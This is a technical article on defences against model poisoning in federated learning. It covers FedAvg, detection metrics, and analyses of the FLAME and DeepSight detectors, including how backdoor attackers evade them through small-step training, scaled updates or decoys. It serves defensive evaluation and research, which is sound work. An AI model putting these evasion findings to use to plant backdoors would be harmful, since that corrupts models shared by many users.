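# Detecting malicious clients in federated learning: precision, recall and the attack success that remains

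## Federated learning, model poisoning and how detectors are scored

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that never leaves the devices where it was produced. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed it at Google, with phones in mind, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. People's photos and typed messages are good training data for image classifiers and next-word prediction, but they are private and there are a great many of them. A central server therefore sends each participating device, or client, a copy of the model. The client trains that copy on its own data and sends back only the resulting change to the model, called its update. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank among the systems that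 use the method.

The server has to take updates from machines it does not control. An attacker who controls a client can send any update, and the server will incorporate it into the model that everyone receives. Researchers call this model poisoning. One defence is a detector, a program on the server that scores incoming updates and discards those that look malicious. Evaluations need to measure separately how many malicious updates the detector catches and how much damage the final model suffers.

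### One training round

In each round, the server picks some clients at random and sends them the current model's parameters, a long list of numbers. Each client trains the model on its own data, usually for several passes. It then subtracts the parameters it received from its new ones and sends the difference, called an update, to the server. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the shared model and starts the next round with the result.

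McMahan and colleagues named the averaging rule federated averaging, or FedAvg. In terms of updates it is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Δₖ

where wₜ is the shared model at the start of round t, Δₖ is the update from client k, nₖ is the number of training examples that client k holds, and n is the total over all clients in the round. A client with 600 of 6,000 examples therefore supplies a tenth of the weight.

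Averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks can produce a useful model if the networks start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of networks that recognise handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The average did better on the full training set than either network alone when both started from the same random parameters, but it was a bad model when they started from different ones. Federated learning meets this condition because every client in a round starts from the model that the server has just sent out.

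The weights nₖ / n rely on clients to report honestly how much data they hold, and a malicious client can claim an enormous dataset. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021), which presents a detector that clusters updates by direction, therefore gives all clients equal weight. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, also uses equal weights. It reports that published experiments are split between the weighted and unweighted rules, which is one of several reasons why numbers from different papers are not directly comparable.

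### Backdoors and untargeted poisoning

Untargeted poisoning is meant to lower the model's overall accuracy. A model with a backdoor handles ordinary inputs normally but gives the output the attacker chose when an input carries a trigger. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an image classifier that labels cars with a racing stripe as birds. The trigger can be a natural feature of the scene, like the stripe, or an artificial one, like a small pattern of pixels that the attacker adds to the image.

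Researchers disagree about which threat deserves more attention. Nguyen and colleagues consider untargeted poisoning the easier problem, since a server can test the uploaded models and notice that they perform badly. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider untargeted poisoning highly relevant to working systems, because it can affect many users and go unnoticed for a long time. Testing is less useful against backdoors, because a backdoored model passes any accuracy test that lacks the trigger, and the server does not know the trigger.

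In the 2018 experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 8 compromised participants out of 80,000 were enough for a word predictor to reach 50% accuracy on the attacker's task. Their attack multiplied the malicious update so that it outweighed the honest ones. A server can counter this by clipping, which scales down any update whose length exceeds a limit. If the limit is τ and an update has length L greater than τ, the server multiplies the update by τ/L. Dao and colleagues tested a one-round attack of this type on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and clipping reduced attack success from 99.4% under plain averaging to 0.0%. Against a similar backdoor that the attackers introduced over 300 rounds without scaling, however, clipping only reduced attack success from 58.2% to 48.9%. Clipping does not change updates within the limit, so the server needs some other way to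 recognise malicious updates of normal length.

### What the server can inspect

The server cannot observe the clients' data or training, so it cannot look for mislabelled images or check that a client followed the procedure, and must judge clients by their updates alone. *BackdoorIndicator* (Li and Dai, 2024) describes the usual defender as having full access to the models that clients upload, but no access to the clients' raw data or its distribution.

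The server may not be able to see each client's update. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic technique that lets the server learn the combined update without seeing any single client's contribution, which protects privacy but also prevents it from scoring clients individually. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assumed in 2018 that secure aggregation would be in use. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine industrial platforms and found that five do not list it, although three of those five list other cryptographic tools that may also hide individual updates. Seven of the nine list no protection against poisoning.

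Even if a detector can read the updates, honest updates differ from one another, which makes malicious ones harder to identify. If every client held a random sample from the same pool of data, their updates would be similar and a malicious one would tend to stand out. Such data is called IID (independent and identically distributed). Real clients' data is usually non-IID, meaning that its distribution differs from client to client. For example, one person photographs dogs and another photographs food, and people with different diseases go to different hospitals.

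Researchers usually have to create this unevenness from a standard dataset. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) divide the clients into one group per class. They send each image to the group for its own class with probability q, and otherwise to one of the other groups. With ten classes, q = 0.1 gives IID data. They use q = 0.5, so about half of a client's images show a single class. Others draw each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, where a lower value of the parameter α gives more uneven data. Dao and colleagues use α = 0.5, Li and Dai use 0.2 in their opening experiment, and *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) uses 0.1. A recall figure from one of these settings need not hold in another. Li and Dai point out that when the data is strongly non-IID, a poisoned update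 trained in small steps can lie closer to a benign update than other benign updates do.

### Distance and clustering

"Closer" can mean two things here. Treat an update as an arrow in a space with one dimension per parameter. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the tips of two arrows a and b:

‖a − b‖ = √( Σⱼ (aⱼ − bⱼ)² )

Cosine distance ignores length and compares direction only:

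1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine distance is 0 for updates that point the same way, 1 for updates at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. It can rank updates differently from Euclidean distance. If an honest update is (1, 0), the update (10, 0) has cosine distance 0 from it and Euclidean distance 9, and the update (0, 1) has cosine distance 1 and Euclidean distance about 1.4. A detector that uses only cosine distance will miss the update that is ten times too long, while one that uses only Euclidean distance will score the update that points in a different direction as less suspicious than the long one.

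Once a detector has the distances between all pairs of updates, it can cluster the updates into groups whose members lie close together. DBSCAN, an older algorithm, needs a fixed radius within which points count as neighbours. Nguyen and colleagues explain that HDBSCAN works out a suitable distance for each cluster from how densely the points lie, so nobody has to set a radius or a number of clusters beforehand. Points that fit no cluster count as outliers.

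For example, nine points on a line at 0, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 30, 35 and 40 appear to form two tight groups of three and one loose group. With a radius of 2, DBSCAN finds the tight groups and labels the other three points outliers. With a radius of 5, it finds the loose group but merges the two tight ones. No radius in between finds all three groups.

HDBSCAN starts by joining all the points with the shortest possible set of links, known as a minimum spanning tree. It then removes links in order of length, longest first, which *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition* (2026) describes as equivalent to gradually shrinking the radius. In the example the link of length 23 goes first and separates the loose group from the other six points. Next the links of length 5 go and the loose group falls apart. Then the link of length 3 goes and the six points split into two threes. The algorithm keeps the groups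 that hold together over a long stretch of this process, and if three points is the smallest group it accepts, it recovers all three. (The full version first stretches distances in sparse regions, so that a stray point does not bridge two clusters.)

Clustering alone does not label any group as malicious. To do that, the server needs a further assumption, commonly that most clients are honest and so the largest cluster is benign.

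### Measuring the detector and measuring the model

In an experiment, the researchers know which clients are malicious, so they can count the detector's mistakes. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, sets out the standard measures for any yes-or-no classifier. The first six rows below apply these measures to clients. The last two rows describe the trained model rather than the detector's decisions.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it describes |
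|---|---|---|
| Recall, or true positive rate | malicious updates flagged ÷ all malicious updates | Detector |
| Miss rate, or false negative rate | malicious updates accepted ÷ all malicious updates (1 − recall) | Detector |
| False positive rate | benign updates flagged ÷ all benign updates | Detector |
| Precision | malicious updates flagged ÷ all updates flagged | Detector |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | Detector |
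| Detection accuracy | clients classified correctly ÷ all clients | Detector |
| Main-task accuracy | ordinary test inputs classified correctly ÷ all ordinary test inputs | Final model |
| Attack success rate | triggered test inputs assigned to the attacker's target ÷ all triggered test inputs | Final model |

Attack success rate, which Li and Dai and some others call "backdoor accuracy", applies to backdoor attacks. The damage from untargeted poisoning is measured by the drop in main-task accuracy.

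Attack success does not always start at zero. Dao and colleagues tested an attack that optimises its trigger against the current shared model. The model already classified up to 60% of triggered CIFAR-10 images as the target class before any malicious client had begun to poison it, so even a perfect detector could not have prevented that part of the attack's success.

Reported attack success also depends on when it is measured. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* measures it after the last of 100 rounds. Chen and colleagues argue that a single final-round figure is not enough because attack success fluctuates, so they average over the last tenth of training. Dao and colleagues average over the last 30 rounds of a 300-round attack and also record the peak. For one defence, which reverses changes that look malicious, average attack success with a simple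 pixel trigger was 11.3%, but the peak was 100%, so a model taken from the peak round would have had a fully working backdoor.

### Why precision depends on the number of attackers

Suppose 100 clients take part and 10 are malicious. The detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. It flags 9 of the 10 malicious clients and 9 of the 90 benign ones, so precision is 9/18, or 50%. Now keep the same detector and let only one client in 100 be malicious. On average it flags 0.9 malicious clients and 9.9 benign ones, and precision falls to 0.9/10.8, about 8%. The detector has not become any worse. There are just fewer attackers for it to find among the same crowd of honest clients. With c benign clients for every malicious one, Powers gives the relation as

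precision = recall / (recall + c × false positive rate)

Detection accuracy can make a useless detector look good when malicious clients are rare. It averages the detector's success rates on malicious and benign clients, weighted by their proportions, so the result then depends mostly on the benign clients. If 10% of clients are malicious, a detector that flags nobody scores 90%, the same as one that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 10% of benign clients. If 1% are malicious, the detector that flags nobody scores 99%, while the other still scores 90%.

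| Malicious clients | Precision | F1 | Detection accuracy | Detection accuracy of a detector that flags nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 79% | 0.84 | 90% | 70% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.64 | 90% | 90% |
| 1% | 8% | 0.15 | 90% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.02 | 90% | 99.9% |

*Calculated for a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%.*

Laboratory tests tend to fall at the top of this table. Dou and colleagues make 30% of clients malicious by default, and *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* uses 4 malicious clients out of 20. Shejwalkar and colleagues objected in 2021 that such proportions are implausible for large systems, because Gboard had about a billion installations and an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. Chen and colleagues settle on 1% to 10%. They also note that random selection makes attacks harder. If the server draws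 10 clients out of 100 each round, an attacker who wants a 99% chance of having at least four clients in a round must control at least 71 of the 100. With a single malicious client in that system, nine rounds in ten contain no attacker, and every flag in those rounds is a false alarm. Dao and colleagues therefore measure precision and recall only in rounds with malicious clients and report the false positive rate for the rest.

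Low precision can also come from a high false positive rate, even when malicious clients are not rare. In tests by Dao and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with 10% of clients malicious, the BackdoorIndicator detector had a recall of 99.2% against one backdoor but a precision of 13.6%, so it discarded more than six benign updates for every malicious one. Only ten clients took part in each round, at least one of them malicious, so the detector must have discarded roughly 70% or more of the benign updates. Flagging all ten clients would have given a recall of 100% and, with one attacker present, a precision of 10%. The detector's 99.2% recall is therefore unimpressive, but seeing this requires the false positive rate.

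Detection accuracy can be calculated from the two error rates and the proportion of attackers, so published tables can be checked for consistency. In the results table of Dou and colleagues, the two error-rate columns appear to be swapped, so the printed false positive rates are probably the rates of missed attackers. For the detector FLDetector on the image dataset STL-10, under an attack that mixes untargeted poisoning with a backdoor, they print a detection accuracy of 0.70, a false positive rate of 1.00 and a false negative rate of 0.00. By their own definitions, those error rates describe a detector that flagged every client, but with 30% of clients malicious, its accuracy would be 0.30, and 0.70 is the accuracy of a detector that flagged none. Their FLAME result on CIFAR-10 under an untargeted attack has the same problem. The printed error rates of 0.09 and 0.28 imply an accuracy of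 0.85 as labelled and 0.78 with the labels exchanged, and the printed accuracy is 0.78.

### The attacker's share after filtering

For the final model, the important quantity is what remains among the updates that the server accepts. Let n clients take part, m of them malicious, and let the detector have recall r and false positive rate f. It accepts about m(1 − r) malicious updates and about (n − m)(1 − f) benign ones. The attacker's share after filtering is therefore approximately

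m(1 − r) / ( m(1 − r) + (n − m)(1 − f) )

In the example with 10 malicious clients out of 100, one malicious update and 81 benign ones pass the detector, so the attacker's share of the updates drops from 10% to 1/82, or 1.2%. False alarms raise this share. If the same detector wrongly flagged half of the benign clients, only 45 benign updates would remain beside the malicious one, and the attacker's share would be 2.2%.

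The condition for filtering to help at all is easiest to see by dividing the malicious updates by the benign ones. Before filtering this ratio is m / (n − m). Afterwards it is

m / (n − m) × (1 − r) / (1 − f)

The ratio shrinks only if r is greater than f. If r equals f, the detector has the same effect on the attack as discarding clients at random, and the malicious share does not change. If r is below f, the server discards a larger fraction of honest updates than of malicious ones, so the defence helps the attacker.

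This happened in a 2024 test of FLAME by Li and Dai, which used CIFAR-10 and ten clients per round, one of them controlled by an attacker. The honest clients trained with a learning rate (the size of the training steps) of 0.05. When the attacker used 0.01, FLAME caught none of the malicious updates and discarded 44.2% of the benign ones. By the formula, this raised the malicious share from 10% to about 17%, and attack success was 83.0%. When the attacker used 0.04, recall was 38.8% and the false positive rate was 40.1%, so filtering left the malicious share almost unchanged at 10.2%, but attack success was higher, at 90.8%. At 0.055, FLAME caught every malicious update and attack success was 13.0%.

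The middle result is a reminder that the formula leaves out two factors. It counts all accepted updates equally, although an update trained in larger steps can carry more of the backdoor. It also covers only one round, although an attacker who gets a little of the backdoor through each time may have hundreds of rounds.

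## FLAME: clustering updates by direction

A backdoored update can differ from honest ones in direction or length, but a careful attacker can make it resemble them in both, so FLAME combines three defences. The server clusters the updates and rejects those that point in unusual directions, clips the long ones, and adds random noise to the averaged model to weaken any remaining backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues presented the method at the USENIX Security conference in 2022. Only the clustering step detects malicious clients, but all three defences affect the measured attack success.

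### Rejecting everything outside the majority

In each round, the server calculates the cosine distance between every pair of updates. It then clusters the updates using HDBSCAN with an unusually large minimum cluster size of n/2 + 1 for n clients, or six out of ten. Because a cluster must contain more than half of the clients, HDBSCAN can form only one, and any updates outside it are outliers. The server accepts the updates in the cluster and rejects the rest.

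The rule works only if most clients are honest. Nguyen and colleagues varied the proportion of malicious clients from 25% to 60% and found that FLAME kept backdoors out only when it was below 50%. Above that, the cluster the server accepts consists mostly of malicious clients.

Earlier detectors split the updates into two groups and removed the smaller one. Nguyen and colleagues object that this removes honest clients in every round without an attacker. It also fails when an attacker has some of its clients send random updates, which form the smaller group, while its backdoored updates sit in the larger group with the honest ones. FLAME treats any update outside the majority cluster as an outlier, so it does not depend on the malicious updates resembling one another. The size rule also limits false alarms, since with ten clients the server can reject at most four, but it may well reject four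 honest clients in a round without an attacker.

FLAME uses cosine distance so that multiplying an update, as attackers often do, doesn't affect the clustering. This works if the server compares updates, but FLAME's published pseudocode passes whole local models to the distance function, and the angle between whole models depends on the length of the updates. Suppose the shared model is (10, 10), an honest update is (1, 0) and a malicious one is (0, 1). The updates are at right angles, so their cosine distance is 1, but the resulting models, (11, 10) and (10, 11), have a cosine distance of only 0.0045. If the attacker multiplies its update by ten, the distance between the updates is still 1, but the distance between the models rises to about 0.067. Two programmers could therefore both follow the paper and build detectors that respond differently to long updates.

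Clustering also requires access to individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. Nguyen and colleagues built a private version in which each client splits its update between two servers, so neither can read it alone. They replaced HDBSCAN with the simpler DBSCAN to save computation. For their largest model, a word predictor with about 20 million parameters, one round with 100 clients still took about six hours. They consider this acceptable for phones, which are often offline anyway.

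### Clipping and noise as a second line of defence

The server next measures the length of every update, including the rejected ones, and clips the accepted updates to the median length, S. If five updates have lengths 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 9, the limit is 1.0, and the longest shrinks to a ninth of its length. As long as most clients are honest, an attacker cannot push the median outside the range of honest lengths.

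Honest updates get shorter as training proceeds, so a fixed limit on update length, though simpler, would not suit every round. Nguyen and colleagues compared fixed limits with the median update length on a model that detects malware in the network traffic of household devices. A fixed limit of 0.5 stopped the backdoor but also reduced main-task accuracy to 0%. A limit of 10 left attack success at 100% once the attacker had poisoned at least 35% of its data. With the median as the limit, attack success was 0% and accuracy stayed high.

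After averaging the clipped updates, the server adds an independent random number to each parameter. The numbers follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation

σ = λ · S, where λ = (1/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

The formula comes from differential privacy, a method of adding enough randomness that the output barely depends on any small part of the data. Nguyen and colleagues reason that the model cannot contain the backdoor if it would come out nearly the same without the poisoned data. The parameter ε sets how much dependence remains. Apart from a small allowance δ, changing the data can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. The guarantee is strong when ε is around 1, but FLAME sets ε to 395 for network traffic, 3,705 for images and 4,191 for text. Even e^395 has 172 digits, so the guarantee rules out practically nothing and the case for the noise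 depends on experiments.

The noise is also small along the direction that strengthens the backdoor. The CIFAR-10 network in the paper has about 2.7 million parameters and λ is 0.001, so the noise as a whole is about 1.6 times as long as the median update (0.001 × √2,700,000). But it is spread over millions of directions, and along any one of them it typically moves the model by S/1000. A malicious update of length S that is one of six accepted updates can move the model by S/6. The noise also changes direction each round, while an attacker can push in the same direction every time, so the noise probably helps least against an attacker who takes part in many rounds.

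In one test on network traffic, with 40 malicious clients out of 100, Nguyen and colleagues looked for the smallest amount of noise that would remove the backdoor. With noise alone, attack success was 100% at σ = 0.01. Raising σ to 0.10 cut it to 0%, but main-task accuracy fell to 54.2%. When clustering and clipping came first, σ = 0.01 was enough to remove the backdoor, and main-task accuracy was 100%. The comparison did not include clustering and clipping without noise, so they may have removed the backdoor on their own.

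### Detection rates and attack success in the original paper

Nguyen and colleagues define "true positive rate" unusually, as the share of flagged updates that were malicious, which is precision. Their "true negative rate" is the share of accepted updates that were benign, or one minus the attacker's share after filtering. The 22.2% true positive rate they report for word prediction is therefore FLAME's precision. Its recall was 100%, because all the updates it accepted were benign.

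| Task | Precision | Attacker's share after filtering | Attack success without a defence | Attack success with FLAME | Main-task accuracy with FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction (Reddit posts) | 22.2% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 22.3% |
| Image classification (CIFAR-10) | 23.8% | 13.8% | 81.9% | 0% | 91.9% |
| Malware detection (network traffic) | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 99.8% |

*Results from 2022, restated in the terms used here. The attacker trains its update to stay close to honest ones and then scales it up.*

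FLAME achieved full recall on two of the three tasks but also produced many false alarms. On word prediction, it rejected about 3.5 honest clients for every malicious one. Main-task accuracy hardly fell, since the word predictor reached only 22.7% without any attack or defence.

On CIFAR-10, nearly one accepted update in seven was malicious, yet attack success was still 0%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the noise. Clipping may have contributed as much, since this attack gets much of its strength from scaling, which clipping cancels. Recall cannot be calculated because, with the 100 clients and 20% malicious that the paper describes, the two reported rates would require 62 rejections, and the clustering rule allows at most 49.

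The FLAME paper also covers three other backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. One splits the trigger into pieces and has each malicious client plant one piece; FLAME reduced its success rate from 93.8% to 3.2%. FLAME cut the success rate of a backdoor that uses rare inputs from 42.8% to 4.0%, though main-task accuracy dropped by five points. The third attack keeps the malicious model within a set distance of the shared one, and its success rate fell from 56.1% to 0.5%. Under an untargeted attack, main-task accuracy was 46.7% without a defence and 91.3% with FLAME.

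The best evidence for clipping and noise comes from a test in which FLAME's clustering filter failed completely. Nguyen and colleagues gave 80 of 200 clients to an attacker who knew how FLAME works. Each malicious client poisoned a random 5% to 20% of its data, so the updates ranged from nearly honest to clearly malicious, with no gap where the clustering could separate them. The filter rejected about 80 honest clients and no malicious ones, which raised the attacker's share of the updates from 40% to 67%. Attack success was 100% with the filter alone, and adding clipping and noise reduced it to 0%.

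Their explanation is that an update close to the honest ones carries only a weak backdoor, which the noise then removes. The test supports this for network traffic, where λ is 0.01, ten times its value for images. By the same calculation as before, the noise there is about seven times as long as the median update. The result may not carry over to image models, where the noise is much weaker.

In an experiment on CIFAR-10, the clients' data became more and more uneven, until each client held images of a single class. The filter stopped detecting the malicious updates, but attack success stayed at 0% and main-task accuracy fell from 91.9% to 91.0%. These figures come from one round near the end of training, so they do not cover an attacker who gets updates past the filter round after round.

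### When the attacker trains in smaller steps

Li and Dai's 2024 test, in which FLAME missed an attacker who trained in small steps, covers that situation. The attacker began planting a small pixel pattern in the model at round 1,200, when the model was already well trained, and was one of the ten clients in each of the next 250 rounds. Random selection would include a single compromised client in only one round in ten, so the test is closer to an attacker who controls a tenth of the clients. Because the attacker's share before filtering was 10% in every round, the share formula can be applied directly.

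The only thing that varied was the attacker's learning rate. Honest clients used 0.05.

| Attacker's learning rate | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Attacker's share after filtering | Attack success with FLAME | Attack success without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 44.2% | 0% | 16.6% | 83.0% | 66.8% |
| 0.025 | 1.6% | 44.0% | 0.4% | 16.3% | 88.1% | 78.3% |
| 0.04 | 38.8% | 40.1% | 9.7% | 10.2% | 90.8% | 79.3% |
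| 0.055 | 100% | 33.6% | 24.9% | 0% | 13.0% | 88.1% |

*Precision and the attacker's share are calculated from the error rates in Li and Dai (2024), averaged over the rounds.*

In all four settings, FLAME rejected about four of the ten updates per round, the most its clustering rule allows. The false positive rate therefore varied only with how often the attacker's update was among those four. When it was, the other three rejections fell on the nine honest clients, a false positive rate of 33.3%. When it wasn't, all four did, which raised the rate to 44.4%. At a learning rate of 0.04, FLAME rejected the attacker's update 38.8% of the time, compared with the 40% expected from rejecting four of the ten updates at random.

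The last column shows that FLAME made the attack more successful in three of the four settings. Without a defence, an attacker that cut its learning rate from 0.055 to 0.01 to be stealthier lost about 21 percentage points of attack success. With FLAME in place, it regained 16 of those points because FLAME rejected honest clients. The attacker did face the trade-off between stealth and attack success that Nguyen and colleagues describe, but the trade-off was too weak here to protect the model.

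At 0.055, the remaining 13.0% probably does not come from the attack, because no malicious update passed the filter. Even a clean model with ten equally common classes would assign about a tenth of the test images to the target class.

It is less obvious why the learning rate should matter so much to a detector that compares only directions. Li and Dai explain that smaller steps leave the malicious model closer to the shared one. That explanation would be enough for a detector using Euclidean distance, but with cosine distance between updates, larger steps should help FLAME only if they also change the update's direction. They may well do so, since a client that takes larger steps gets further towards the backdoor in the same number of steps. If the server compares whole models, as in the pseudocode, the update's length matters directly.

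Li and Dai tested FLAME in 48 settings, combining four training methods for the attacker with four types of backdoor and three starting rounds. Recall was at most 5.2% in every setting, and attack success was higher with FLAME than with no defence in 40 of them. In six of the eight exceptions, the attack began at round 400, the earliest of the three starting rounds.

Having more attackers did not make them easier to detect. When Li and Dai put four malicious clients among the ten, recall was 0% and the false positive rate was 61.6%. The malicious clients' share of the updates rose from 40% before filtering to about 63% after it, much as it had in the network-traffic test of Nguyen and colleagues. Malicious clients with the same goal can send similar updates, and on uneven data these may form a tighter group than the honest ones do. Attack success was 97.3% on CIFAR-10 but 0% in the network-traffic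 test.

Results conflict on whether uneven data makes FLAME less effective. *FTA* (2023), which presents a backdoor attack with a flexible trigger, reports that FLAME filtered out other attacks well on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, but did worse on Tiny-ImageNet and on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. The paper attributes this to honest updates resembling each other less when clients' data differs. Li and Dai found the opposite pattern at the highest learning rate, where recall was 100% on their most uneven data (α = 0.2) and 54.4% on their most even (α = 0.9). They note this but don't explain it. At learning rates of 0.025 and below, recall was at most 1.6% however they divided the data, so the attacker's learning rate mattered more than the unevenness.

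FLAME can still catch attackers who try less hard to blend in. In 2025 tests on CIFAR-10 by Dou and colleagues, 30% of clients carried out an untargeted attack. The error columns in the published results appear to be swapped. If so, FLAME's recall was 91% and its false positive rate was 28%. Removing the flagged clients would then cut the attacker's share of clients from 30% to about 5%.

### Missed attackers and wrongly rejected clients

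Missing an attacker leaves its share unchanged, but wrongly rejecting other clients increases it. At a learning rate of 0.01, these false alarms raised the attacker's share from 10% to 17%.

Two other detectors in the same experiment help separate the effects. RFLBAT compresses the updates to a few dimensions and removes outliers. Multi-Krum keeps the updates closest to their neighbours in Euclidean distance. At a learning rate of 0.01, both missed almost every malicious update, as FLAME did, but RFLBAT rejected only 12.2% of honest updates and Multi-Krum 44.2%. Attack success was 67.3% with RFLBAT, nearly the same as the 66.8% without a defence, and 86.7% with Multi-Krum. The pattern was the same at a learning rate of 0.025.

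At 0.04, RFLBAT rejected 12.9% of honest updates, and attack success was still 90.3%, eleven points above the undefended figure. Li and Dai report a single number for each of these settings, but attack success can vary a good deal between runs. In a separate experiment that they repeated three times, the standard deviation was 15 points. A single difference of ten points is therefore weak evidence. But in the comparison across learning rates and data splits, attack success was higher with FLAME than without a defence in all ten settings where recall was below 99%, which is unlikely to be chance.

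When recall is complete, false alarms do not help the attacker. At 0.055, three out of four rejected clients were honest, but the backdoor still failed because none of the accepted updates came from the attacker. False alarms do harm the honest clients and the model, which is trained without the rejected updates, but the harm can be small. Nguyen and colleagues ran FLAME on network traffic with only honest clients and needed 1.67 extra rounds on average, and never more than four, to come within 1% of the usual accuracy. However, if the same people are rejected every time because their data is unusual, the model may work poorly for them without any visible drop in average accuracy.

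FLAME gave little protection when it caught only some of the malicious updates. On the most evenly distributed data, with a learning rate of 0.055, it caught 54.4% of them and reduced the attacker's average share from 10% to 7.6%. Attack success was 90.6%, compared with 90.1% without a defence. On EMNIST, another set of handwritten characters, recall was 41% and attack success was 97.6%. Each round had only one attacker, so FLAME either removed the malicious update or kept it as one of about six, with more weight than it would have had without FLAME. Over a long attack, the rounds in which it was kept were frequent enough to plant the backdoor.

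### The reply from FLAME's authors

Several attack papers have claimed to defeat FLAME. In an extended version of their paper, Nguyen and colleagues reply that the critics did not understand the method or apply it correctly, and that their evaluations are incomplete, with "handpicked results chosen selectively". They maintain that FLAME repels the attacks and name one, 3DFed, which disguises malicious updates with noise and sends decoys.

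The first charge is right in at least one case. Xu and co-workers, who studied backdoors in federated models of graph data, claimed that their attack could bypass FLAME. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Xu's group had implemented only the clustering, without clipping or noise, and corrected the claim after the two groups discussed it. The omission is serious because these two steps reduced attack success from 100% to 0% in the network-traffic test. *FTA* reports over 99% attack success against FLAME on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, but it describes FLAME mainly as a clustering filter, so its test may also have left out clipping and noise.

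Li and Dai's results are harder to dismiss. They describe all three steps, and they also tested 3DFed. With two malicious clients in ten, FLAME's recall was 3.3%, and attack success was 93.0%, compared with 78.6% without a defence. Selective reporting also seems a poor explanation for low recall in all 48 settings. However, Li and Dai had an interest in the outcome because they were introducing a competing detector, BackdoorIndicator, and their attacker was present in every round, which favours the attack.

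Their description of FLAME also differs from the original in ways that could affect the result. They take the median length of the accepted updates only, which should matter little here because an attacker who trains in small steps sends short updates that clipping would rarely shorten. More importantly, they add noise to each update before averaging, whereas the original adds it once to the average. Averaging partly cancels independent noise, so with six accepted updates the noise in the final model would be about 40% as strong as in the original (1/√6). They also do not specify ε and δ, which determine the strength of the noise.

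This weakens the case against FLAME as a complete defence, but not the case against its filter. Clustering comes before clipping and noise, so too little noise cannot directly explain why the filter missed the attacker. Nguyen and colleagues also report a test in which the filter flagged no malicious clients. It is still disputed whether clipping and noise can remove a backdoor from an image model after the filter has failed for hundreds of rounds. Nguyen and colleagues' single-round result on uneven CIFAR-10 data does not settle this. A fair test would need to run Li and Dai's attack against the original algorithm with its published noise settings.

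## DeepSight: inferring what data a client trained on

FLAME rejects updates that point in an unusual direction, whether they contain a backdoor or come from an honest client with unusual data. *DeepSight* (Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, NDSS 2022), which shares some authors with FLAME, tries to tell these cases apart by estimating what each client trained on. It looks for clients whose training data covers suspiciously few labels. A label is the correct answer attached to a training example, such as the class of an image or the next word in a sentence.

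### Why poisoned data should be less varied

A backdoor is usually a much simpler task than the one the model is meant to learn. A word predictor has to handle a huge range of sentences, while a backdoor may only need to make it suggest "delicious" after "pasta from astoria tastes". If that sentence makes up half of a malicious client's data, half of the client's labels come from five words in a vocabulary of 50,000.

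An attacker could hide this by poisoning less of its data, but Rieger and colleagues argue that the backdoor would then be too weak to survive averaging with the honest updates. The attacker could multiply its update to strengthen the backdoor, but DeepSight, like FLAME, clips updates to the median length. Unlike FLAME, it adds no noise. In their network-traffic experiments, an attacker facing a server that clips updates had to poison at least 20% of its data to have much effect.

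### Three signals from the output layer

The last layer of a classifier has one neuron for each label. Training on an example mainly changes the neuron for that example's label, so frequent labels leave large changes behind. DeepSight measures the change to neuron i in the update from client k as its energy:

Eₖᵢ = |Δbₖᵢ| + Σₕ |Δwₖᵢₕ|

Here Δbₖᵢ is the change in the neuron's bias (a constant added to its input) and Δwₖᵢₕ is the change in its connection to neuron h of the previous layer. The server then squares the energies and divides by their total to get the normalised update energy:

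Cₖᵢ = Eₖᵢ² / Σⱼ Eₖⱼ²

An attacker who multiplies its update by ten also multiplies every energy by ten, but normalisation cancels the factor. The normalised energies therefore roughly indicate how often each label occurred in the client's data, whatever the length of the update.

Threshold exceedings condense this picture into a single number. For a model with P labels, the server counts how many neurons have a normalised energy above a cutoff:

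TEₖ = number of neurons i with Cₖᵢ > max(0.01, 1/P) · maxⱼ Cₖⱼ

Suppose a model has four labels, so the cutoff is a quarter of the largest normalised energy. An honest client's energies are 4, 3, 3 and 3, which normalise to 0.37, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.21. All four are above the cutoff of 0.09, so the client has four threshold exceedings. A malicious client's energies are 10, 2, 2 and 1, which normalise to 0.92, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.01. Only the first is above the cutoff of 0.23, so this client has one threshold exceeding.

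Division differences use the model's outputs instead of its parameters. The server has no real data to test the models on, so it generates M = 20,000 random inputs. For each label it compares the probability from the client's model Wₖ with the probability from the shared model G that the client started from:

Dₖᵢ = (1/M) Σₘ f(sₘ; Wₖ)ᵢ / f(sₘ; G)ᵢ

where f(sₘ; W)ᵢ is the probability that model W gives label i on random input sₘ. A value of 2 means that the client's training doubled the label's probability on average. The predictions themselves are meaningless, but a model that has seen one label very often tends to favour it on any input. Clients with similar data should therefore have similar division differences.

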